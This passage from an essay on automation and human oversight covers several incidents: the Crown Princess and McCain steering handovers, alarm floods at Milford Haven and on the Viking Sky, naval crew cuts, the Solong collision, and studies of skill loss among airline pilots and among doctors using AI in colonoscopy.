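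Instead, the captain handed over the problem unsolved. At 3.18 he told the second officer, "Okay, you got the conn." Four minutes later he left the bridge with the staff captain, although the ship had begun to swing again. The second officer had taken a three-day course on this kind of system two years earlier but had not used one at sea until he joined the ship that month. He told investigators that he had asked earlier about going back to hand steering and that the captain had refused, but they could not confirm this from the bridge recording.

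At 3.24 the second officer saw a red bar showing a fast turn to port. He switched off the autopilot, which also cancelled its rudder limit, and turned the wheel 10 degrees to port when he meant to go to starboard. He then turned it back and forth in wider and wider movements. A fourth officer told him repeatedly that the rudders were at port ten, and he replied that he was coming over to starboard, but he turned the wheel 30 degrees to port. Fifty-two seconds after he took the wheel, the ship was leaning about 24 degrees. Furniture and people slid across the decks, and 298 people were injured, 14 of them seriously.

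He was judging his commands before the ship had time to respond to them, because the rudders moved only about 3 degrees a second, far more slowly than he was turning the wheel. At one point he held the wheel to starboard for seven seconds, long enough to move the rudders about 21 degrees. They had been about 30 degrees to port, so they would still have been about 9 degrees to port when he turned the wheel back. This fits the ship's recorder, which shows the rudders staying to port throughout.

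He also pulled back the throttle, but the captain had earlier given control of the engines to the engine room, so the speed did not drop at once. The delay probably made little difference, because the ship reached its greatest lean eight seconds later. It would have mattered more if he had tried to slow down when he first took over.

The NTSB named the second officer's wheel commands as the probable cause, with the senior officers' handling of the autopilot, their departure from the bridge and poor training as contributing factors. It thought he should have put the wheel amidships and slowed the ship. He was probably right to switch off the autopilot, since the NTSB did not fault him for it and a university study for the manufacturer found that the autopilot could not have coped in those conditions. But he took over without knowing why the ship was swinging. The NTSB was less consistent in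 explaining his steering, because it found no shortcoming in his training that could account for his commands, yet also concluded that he lacked emergency ship-handling skills.

### What a planned handover needs

Everyone on a bridge should be able to see who controls each function. On the *Crown Princess* it was clear who had the conn, but the second officer could not tell from this that the engine room controlled the engines. A useful display would show the steering, each throttle and the current mode separately, and name the station in control of each. Physical levers do part of this for the throttles because their position is visible to anyone who looks.

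Both sides should confirm a transfer, and the request has to show which function is being transferred. In a hypothetical example, a sailor selects the wrong function once in every 200 transfers, and a partner at the other station misses one such mistake in ten, so one transfer in 2,000 goes wrong. But if the partner sees only a prompt to accept control, a partner who is expecting a transfer will accept every time, and the rate goes back to one in 200. Such a prompt would not have helped much on the *McCain*, where both people at the lee helm thought they were moving the throttles. A prompt reading "steering" at the helmsman's station might well have stopped them.

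The receiving station's rudder setting should also match the current rudder angle before the station takes control. If the stern station's setting had matched the actual angle, taking control there would not have swung the rudders hard to port.

Two people can't confirm a handover if one station has failed or is unattended, so the crew need an emergency button that lets one person take control. The button should always bring control to the same place, and the crew should practise using it beforehand. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a ship leaving its berth in the Houston Ship Channel in 2023. When the crew transferred steering control from one side of the bridge to the centre, the rudder swung hard to port, although they had found no fault in tests before departure. The chief officer pressed the ordinary transfer button several times without success. After about a minute the master regained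 control with the emergency override, too late to avoid hitting a moored ship.

The person taking over also needs enough time to learn what is going on while the person handing over is still there. After the *Crown Princess* accident, Princess Cruises introduced checklists for transferring the conn and for switching automatic steering on or off. It also told captains that they or a deputy should stay on the bridge after leaving port until the ship and the watch were settled. These rules closely match the circumstances of the accident, but the company gave the NTSB no results from them. They also can't cover a sudden takeover from a machine, when a person may have only seconds to act. In that case, the safest first action is one the officer can take without first working out what is wrong, such as slowing down.

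Finally, crews should not rearrange the controls at the busiest moment. The NTSB concluded that doing this near other ships increased the risk on the *McCain*, and Soule calls the captain's order the event that triggered the collision. The captain had a sensible reason, since one sailor was struggling to do two jobs. But it would have been better to split those jobs before the ship entered the strait, because the same slip in open water would have left the ship turning slowly while the crew worked out which console had the steering. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer had all raised the need for the larger team that Navy policy required in narrow waters, but the captain had decided against it to give the crew more time to sleep.

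## Alarms and crew size: staffing for the quiet hours

The captain of the *John S. McCain* kept his bridge team small so that more of the crew could sleep. Automation makes this kind of choice harder because it removes most work when things run smoothly and can add work in an emergency. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called equipment with this effect "clumsy automation".

The extra work has several sources. When a controller reaches its limits, the operators must take over its whole job at once, often along with the jobs of other controllers that the same fault has knocked out. They then have to work out what the controllers had been doing as well as what is wrong with the plant. Each automatic system also adds its own sensors and alarms, and one fault can set off hundreds of alarms.

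A crew that is big enough on average can therefore be much too small for the worst hour. In an invented example, a plant has emergencies in 20 of the year's 8,760 hours. The table gives the work in each hour as the number of operators it would keep fully busy.

| | Normal hour | Emergency hour | Average over the year | Emergency work that an average-sized crew can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 3 | 4 | 3.002 | 3 of 4 parts |
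| After automation | 1 | 5 | 1.009 | 1 of 5 parts |

The emergencies hardly affect the average, so a manager who relies on it will cut the crew from three operators to one. Before automation, the routine work justified having three operators, who were nearly enough for an emergency. After automation, any operator beyond the first has little to do for 8,740 hours a year.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the staff spent about five hours trying to restore normal operation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that liquid hydrocarbons had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where a refinery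 burns off unwanted gas. One of those pipes broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

The operators had a poor chance of finding the cause on their screens. HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, records that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The screens also gave no overview of the process. To check the valve reading, an operator would have had to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out. HSE recommended displays that show the state of the whole process and, where useful, include such a comparison.

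The operators also faced an alarm flood, meaning more alarms in a short period than the people on duty can read and act on. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) report on a later accident, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024). That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, so even if the operators had shared them equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

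Two more operators would have raised the time per alarm to just under ten seconds, still too short to diagnose anything, and they would have seen the same wrong valve reading. Extra people might have helped earlier in the five hours, when somebody could have stepped back from the alarms and asked where the liquid was going. But in the last 11 minutes, fewer alarms would have helped much more than extra operators.

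HSE also found that the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Shutting down early is a good option for a small crew because it removes much of the work the crew can't keep up with. Operators need to know beforehand which conditions call for a shutdown, and managers have to accept the lost production, as they do when a car worker stops the line.

The £48 million loss at Milford Haven gives a rough idea of what an extra operator could be worth. At an assumed £40 an hour, keeping one more operator on duty around the clock costs about £350,000 a year. That pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident that size by about 0.7 percentage points, or one fewer accident every 137 years. Few plants have records that could show whether one more operator makes that much difference. Spending the same £350,000 on labour to remove useless alarms might well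 reduce the risk more.

### How many alarms a person can handle

After Milford Haven, HSE contributed to EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. The guide gives benchmarks for the number of alarms that reach one operator, and the NSIA calls it an accepted guide to good practice.

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgment in the guide |
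|---|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| | One every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| | One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

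Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when an operator gets ten or more alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven there were about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes.

These are rules of thumb based on the number of alarms, and they don't account for the work each one causes. Nine alarms that each require a phone call and a trip to the plant could overwhelm an operator, while 30 that all come from one failed pump might be easy to understand. Dividing the total by the number of operators also assumes that they can split the alarms. That works when two people look after separate units, but much less well when one fault affects both units.

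### The *Viking Sky*

On the afternoon of 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion in a storm off Hustadvika, on the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. Four diesel generators supplied the electricity for its propellers. One was out of service, and the other three had too little lubricating oil. As the ship pitched and rolled, air got into the oil supply, the pressure dropped, and automatic protection stopped the generators. The ship drifted to within its own length of running aground before the engineers restored enough power to move it.

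Automatic protection shut down each engine separately, which left the ship with no engines running. After the first two generators stopped at 1.45 p.m., the ship slowed to below 6 knots and its stabilisers retracted automatically. This made it roll more heavily just when the remaining engine needed a steady oil supply. The crew put the stabilisers out again by hand and restarted one generator, but the ship blacked out completely at 1.58.

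About 1,000 alarms registered in the engine control room in the next ten seconds. At an assumed five seconds each, just reading them would have taken 83 minutes. All of them had the same priority, so a refrigerator door left open looked as important as an engine stopping for lack of oil pressure. The cause of the first two shutdowns had already been hard to spot, because it appeared on the alarm list about eight seconds after the shutdowns, by which time some 50 other alarms had registered.

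It took the engineers 14 minutes to begin adding oil, another ten to connect the first generator and 15 more to get both propulsion motors working. The NSIA acknowledges that the flood of alarms doesn't fully explain the first delay. The low oil level and pressure had also been marked in red on the engine diagrams since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout, and the engineers were mostly using those diagrams instead of the alarm list. The investigators suggest that the engineers were under stress and concentrated on restarting the engines without first finding out why they had stopped.

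Restarting them was hard too. The engineers had to clear the fault at the engine, start the engine there and reset it again in the control room. Several attempts failed because they did these steps in the wrong order. They had practised recovering from blackouts, but never from one with no standby generator.

The *Viking Sky* had 459 crew, so the number on board was not the problem. The engineer on watch phoned the chief engineer when the first generators stopped, and the chief reached the control room about six minutes later. A company that relies on calling for help has to allow for that delay and for the time new arrivals need to understand the situation. It also has to make sure that they have practised the emergency. The ship's managers later put a blackout procedure on the control room wall and added a separate screen showing only blackout alarms. These changes address what went wrong,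 though the report includes no results from their use.

### Alarms that nobody believes

Before the blackout, the crew received five low-oil alarms, one on the first night of the voyage and four on the morning of the accident. Engineers acknowledged all five and did nothing else, and the alarms cleared within minutes. The ship's managers and the engine maker had not told the engineers what the minimum oil level should be.

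The engineers had reasons to distrust the alarms. The tank sensors could measure a column of water 15 metres high, but the oil was only about half a metre deep, so the possible error relative to the depth was more than 30 times larger. A mistake in the computer model of one tank made its reading 568 litres too low. Manual measurements regularly disagreed with the sensors, and the engineers trusted the manual ones, but they had no minimum to compare these with either.

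When the ship was new, the alarm for one tank went off below 4.5 cubic metres. Five months later the limit was 3.0, and by the day of the accident it was below 2.3. The NSIA thinks the crew probably lowered the limits to reduce the number of alarms. Manual measurement showed that the tank held about 3.1 cubic metres on the morning of the accident, compared with 5.3 on delivery. So the oil was low, as the alarms had indicated, even though the readings were inaccurate.

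People often come to distrust alarms because most alarms for rare faults are false, even when the equipment is fairly good. Suppose one check in 1,000 meets a real fault, the alarm catches 90 per cent of faults, and it sounds falsely in 5 per cent of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also sounds in 5 per cent of the 99,900 sound cases, which is 4,995 false alarms:

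share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

An operator who responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong 55 times for every real fault. If each response takes five minutes, the crew spends about 4.7 hours responding to alarms for each fault it finds. A crew sized for the quiet hours may not have that much time, so its members will begin to acknowledge alarms without investigating them.

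Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake if the fault is serious. The chance of a fault is 0.1 per cent beforehand, 1.8 per cent after an alarm, and about 0.01 per cent if the alarm stays silent. The operator therefore learns something from each alarm, but not enough to justify dropping everything else.

| Change to the alarm | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
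|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Catches every fault | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| False alarms in 1% of sound cases | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| False alarms in 0.1% of sound cases | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Sounds only if two independent sensors agree | 81 | about 250 | 24% |

Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps, because nearly all the false alarms come from the much larger number of cases with no fault. Requiring two sensors to agree removes 95 per cent of the false alarms but misses nine more faults, and it works only if the sensors don't share a source of error. On the morning of the accident, 88 tank warnings went off on the *Viking Sky* at about the same time and cleared within two minutes. The investigators traced them to the air-pressure sensors that all the tank readings used for reference, so agreement between two of those tanks would not have shown that either warning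 was real.

The engineers heard about 50 alarms in the watch from 4 to 8 a.m. and 150 in the next one. The later rate, one every 1.6 minutes, was higher than the one EEMUA 191 calls likely to be too demanding. Without the 88 tank warnings, it would have been about one every four minutes. The liner *Queen Mary 2* had a similar problem in 2010, when an electrical explosion left the ship without propulsion for nearly an hour. During the previous watch, the duty engineer had been acknowledging about one alarm a minute. He acknowledged the ones that pointed to the coming failure but did not act on them.

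The International Maritime Organization adopted a standard in 2010 that sorts bridge alarms into four levels of urgency, but nothing similar covered engine rooms. The NSIA wants Norway to propose such a standard. In the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, director general Knut Arild Hareide agrees that several findings call for action but says the authority does not endorse all of the report's recommendations and conclusions.

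### Fewer sailors, more maintenance

The US Navy cut the crews of its surface ships under a programme called "optimal manning", which ran from 2003 to 2012. The Navy expected labour-saving equipment, revised routines and more work by people ashore to make up for the smaller crews.

*Navy Force Structure* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results of cutting ships' crews. Smaller crews cost less, but for most kinds of ship maintenance costs rose by more than the saving, and the backlog of postponed repairs grew. Navy officials attributed this to the smaller crews, longer deployments and other causes. The audit shows that the promised savings in total cost had not appeared, but it can't separate the effect of smaller crews from the other causes, so it doesn't prove that cutting crews wasted money.

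The GAO also criticised how the Navy calculated the number of sailors a ship needed. The calculation assumed an 81-hour working week at sea and didn't fully count the work sailors do in port. In a 2014 Navy study of destroyers, sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, a third more than the plan allowed. That left them about 8.6 hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. Sailors had to give up rest to do the work the plan left out, and a tired crew is less able to handle an emergency.

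The Navy's littoral combat ships, small warships designed for operations near the coast, relied even more on automation and had a planned core crew of 40. By the time the GAO reported in 2014 on the overseas deployment of the first one, the *Freedom*, the Navy had raised its core crew to 50. Its sailors still slept about six hours a day, short of the Navy's standard of eight.

### The case that smaller crews are safe

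*Crew Size and Maritime Safety* (1990), by a committee of the US National Research Council, examined decades in which merchant shipping companies had automated engine rooms and cut their crews. The committee found no sign that smaller crews had made ships less safe, and accident records had generally improved as crews shrank. But it was concerned about fatigue and thought the available data too poor for a firm conclusion.

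The improvement is evidence against the idea that any cut in crew is dangerous. But ships also gained better radar, navigation aids and engines in those decades, which could have hidden some harm from smaller crews. If better equipment reduced accidents by 40 per cent and smaller crews then raised them by 20 per cent, the accident rate would still fall by 28 per cent (0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72), and the trend alone would make both changes look successful.

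The naval and merchant findings can both be right, because the ships differ in how much work comes at the peak. A cargo ship on a long crossing has few tasks that need many people at once, and modern engines need less attention than old ones. A warship has to fight fires, launch boats and repair damage while still operating. A figure for total crew doesn't show this difference in peak work.

The committee therefore wanted the US Coast Guard to set crew sizes by analysing the tasks on each ship. HSE later published a similar method for chemical plants, developed by the consultancy Entec in 2001. Assessors take the worst realistic emergencies and check whether the people on duty could detect each one, diagnose it and bring the plant back under control in time. This is a much better basis for staffing than average workload, but it depends on the assessors thinking of the right emergencies. The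 engineers on the *Viking Sky* had practised for a blackout, but not for the kind that happened.

### Alone on the bridge of the *Solong*

At 9.47 a.m. on 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the east coast of England with just over 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel. The collision set both ships on fire and killed Mark Pernia, a member of the *Solong*'s crew. The *Solong* carried 14 people, but only its master, Vladimir Motin, was on the bridge.

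The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) published an interim report on the early facts. According to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*, Motin took over at 7 a.m. as the only watchkeeper, and visibility varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. Crowley, the tanker's operator, replied that watch requirements differ for ships at anchor.

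The court in London heard that the tanker had been visible on the *Solong*'s radar for 36 minutes, according to The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast*, and that the *Solong* was doing 15.2 knots when it struck. Motin did not slow down, call for help or sound an alarm. He told the court that he had seen the tanker and tried to steer away, but had pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. If true, that was a mode error. The judge called this account "extremely implausible", according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”*. A jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026, and the judge jailed him for six years.

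Motin said he waited until the tanker was one nautical mile away before he tried to turn. At 15.2 knots, that left just under four minutes to notice that the ship wasn't turning and do something else. If he had acted when the tanker first appeared on radar, he would have had nine miles to find the mistake.

Motin had also switched off the watch alarm, a device that makes the officer on the bridge respond at intervals and calls other people if nobody does. The international standard for these alarms sets the interval at 3 to 12 minutes and lets only the master change the settings. That stops a junior officer from turning off the alarm because the prompts are annoying, but it doesn't protect the ship when the master is the lone watchkeeper. A better rule would require that a second person, or the company ashore, be told whenever the alarm is off.

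Even a working watch alarm only checks that somebody is there to press a button. Motin denied that he had fallen asleep or left the bridge. If that was true, he would have answered between 3 and 12 prompts from a working alarm while the tanker was on his radar, and the ship could still have hit it. A lookout could have seen the tanker between one and eight minutes before the collision, given the reported visibility and the ship's speed, and could have asked the master about it.

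The ship's safety depended on one person noticing, deciding and steering correctly, with nobody else there to see when he didn't. The court ruled only on whether he was guilty of a crime, so its verdict doesn't settle how many people a ship should have on its bridge. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* reports that the MAIB wrote in its annual report of July 2025 that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use the alert functions that would warn them. The MAIB has since issued a safety flyer for fishing crews, *Is your watch alarm operational?*, on the dangers of fatigue and keeping watch alone, after the fishing vessel *Crystal Stream* ran aground in Scotland in June 2025 and was lost.

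Accident reports alone can't show how much a second person on the bridge lowers the risk. But the *Solong* had 13 other people on board, and putting one of them on the bridge in patchy visibility would not have required a larger crew.

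## Losing the skill needed to take over

Extra people on duty help only if they can still do the machine's work when it stops. The *Viking Sky* had enough engineers, but they had never practised the kind of restart they needed.

"Deskilling" can mean that a job comes to demand less skill or that a person loses skill by not using it. Either can happen without the other. Someone who joins a plant after automation may have an undemanding job but lose no skill, because they never had the older skill. An airline pilot's job still requires flying by hand, but a pilot who seldom does it may get worse at it. The first mainly affects pay, status and control over the work, while the second makes taking over from the automation more dangerous.

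### Jobs that demand less

James Bright of Harvard Business School visited some of the most automated American factories of the 1950s for *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from hand work to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. He found that the skill operators needed rose over the first few levels, while a person still guided a powered tool, and then fell as machines took over control. Repair work was a partial exception. Many managers had expected automation to require more skilled workers.

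Harry Braverman used Bright's findings as evidence for a stronger claim in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution to pay less for labour and control it more closely, and that machines help them do this. Bright and Braverman largely agree on what happened to operators' jobs but differ on the cause. If skill depends on how automatic a machine is, as Bright's account implies, two equally automatic machines should leave operators with similar jobs. Braverman would expect managers choosing between them to pick the one that takes more skill away from workers.

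The historian David Noble described something close to that choice in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to make a machine tool cut metal automatically. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and recorded them on tape as numbers. Only record-playback captured the machinist's skill on the tape. General Electric developed a record-playback system in the 1940s, but the US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at MIT and later bought the machines for its contractors. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because managers and engineers wanted to move control of the work from the shop floor to the office.

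Noble's critics reply that numerical control had technical advantages. Record-playback could only repeat cuts that a machinist could make by hand, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces. Recording also tied up a machine, whereas a programmer could prepare or correct a tape elsewhere. These are good reasons to choose numerical control for aircraft parts, even for a manager with no interest in controlling machinists. They are weaker for small workshops that made simple parts, so they don't entirely answer Noble.

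Bryn Jones raised a different objection in *Destruction or Redistribution of Engineering Skills?* (1982). He compared British plants that used numerical control and found that operators' work varied with factors such as the product, the labour market and the unions. Noble himself described workshops that still needed experienced machinists because tapes contained mistakes and cutting tools wore down. Managers may have wanted to remove the skill, but the machines didn't reliably do so. The history supports the narrower claim that designers and managers can choose, within limits, who keeps the skill.

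Both meanings of deskilling apply to monitoring. Bainbridge observed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring sometimes insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified. But her account of takeover suggests that the pay may be fair, because the same workers must take over when the plant is hardest to control.

### Why a takeover needs more than ordinary skill

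Bainbridge's argument begins with manual control skills. When experienced process operators move a plant from one steady value to another, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot the new value in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the plant instead of controlling it may therefore handle it like a beginner.

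This also makes diagnosis harder. An out-of-practice operator can't predict the effect of a change as a skilled one can, and has to wait for the result. If the temperature swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. Correcting the swing adds work. The second officer of the *Crown Princess* had this kind of trouble at the wheel.

To deal with an unusual fault, an operator has to work out a new strategy from an understanding of how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought they acquired it only by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute because trainees have no framework to give the facts meaning. Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem either if the supervisor hasn't been practising.

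Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. People in control of a process remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, for example that a tank will need attention in 20 minutes. This knowledge takes time to build up, which is why operators of manual plants came in early. Somebody who suddenly has to take over can read the instruments but lacks this knowledge.

A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so the usual actions may not work and there may be little time. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has tended to produce the opposite.

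She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant had often run it by hand. Their successors will start as monitors and cannot learn the same skills from that job. A plant may therefore perform well for years after automation, giving its managers good reason to think that monitoring is enough, until the former manual operators retire. Records from those early years would not reveal the problem, because the plant's safety still depended on skills learned in manual work.

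The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish how fast each skill fades or how much loss is dangerous. Airline pilots are a good group to study because they use automation for most of a flight and researchers can test them in realistic simulators.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and making calculations. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying and are supposed to monitor the automation.

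Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. Each flew in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice. In one comparison, the pilots flew an arrival with everything automatic, then by hand with a flight director (a display showing which way to move the controls), then by hand without it.

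| Errors during the arrival, out of 48 chances each | Fully automatic | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand skills to be mostly intact. But the pilots made more speed and altitude errors by hand, and 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

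The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and selects each leg of the route. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum altitude and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, but their serious mistakes came from not checking where they were and what they had to do next.

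The researchers also switched off the cockpit's warnings of instrument failure and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, only 11 looked at another altimeter, and all five who didn't strayed from their assigned altitude. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* also failed to make this kind of independent check, but these pilots had already noticed a problem.

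In the third fault, every airspeed reading was wrong. All but one of the pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off between four and 13 times. A similar problem preceded the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Marine Link's *Automated Skill Erosion* (2016) recounts that inconsistent airspeed measurements disconnected the autopilot, the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

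Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, so they found weak skills and inferred that the skills had faded. The inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 pilots reported considerable early training in it. It's weaker for instrument faults, because three of the pilots did not report such training.

About every two minutes during the study, an experimenter asked each pilot what kind of thing they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the automation closely keep their skills. With 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and something else could explain it, such as an interest in flying that both holds a pilot's attention and improves their navigation.

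Larger studies are less reassuring about hand skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, a thesis from Cranfield University, also found that recent hand flying mattered more than long experience. An examiner judged a significant proportion of the pilots in that study to be poor at a demanding manual task.

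These results are compatible with Casner's, because hand skills can become less precise long before they fail. His team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being off altitude by 300 feet, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. The comparison of short-haul and long-haul crews also has a weakness, since airlines don't assign pilots to the two at random, but the result fits the other evidence on recent practice.

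Pilots may not notice the loss themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence on all five, although they believed they were still highly skilled. If an airline relies on its pilots to ask for practice, they may ask too late.

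### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems now analyse the camera image during the examination and mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once they had the AI, the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The study left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had on average nearly 28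 years' experience.

| Period and method | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjusting for the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the missed adenomas were probably mostly less serious.

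The study can't show that AI caused the fall. It was retrospective, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

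Age alone can't explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age to account for the whole 6.0-point fall in detection, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points (6.0 ÷ 20.8), but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

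In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to AI after its introduction. The paper also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal changes as another possible explanation.

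The results with AI on raise a further doubt, because those examinations should have done at least as well as the old unaided ones if the doctors had only become worse at working without help. They found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, and the later examinations with and without AI together found them in 24.0 per cent. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could produce this pattern by lowering detection in every examination, as could AI that made doctors less attentive whether it was on or off.

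Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months from time alone. The same reasoning makes it surprising that AI could erode their skills so fast. Their explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors were searching less carefully but still knew how to recognise an adenoma, and they might recover soon after the AI was gone.

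*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway who did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. The study measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share went from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them ended higher than they began and three lower. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That final figure was not significantly different from the start once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

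Pedersen and colleagues concluded that there was no lasting loss and suggested that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but the trial is too small to exclude a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth could have been as much as 24 per cent lower after AI than before. That would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors were still learning and did their last-stage examinations about 17 months after the first stage on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

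Neither study shows whether AI makes these doctors worse. A trial that assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it over the same months would separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in patients and workload.

### Keeping the skill

The most direct remedy is to schedule manual work. In the pilot studies, recent practice was the best predictor of performance, but the practice has to include the skills that fade. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which exercises manual control but still has them following steering cues on the display. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, and it gives no practice in navigation. A better exercise would have pilots work out their position and next step themselves, then compare their answer with the computer's.

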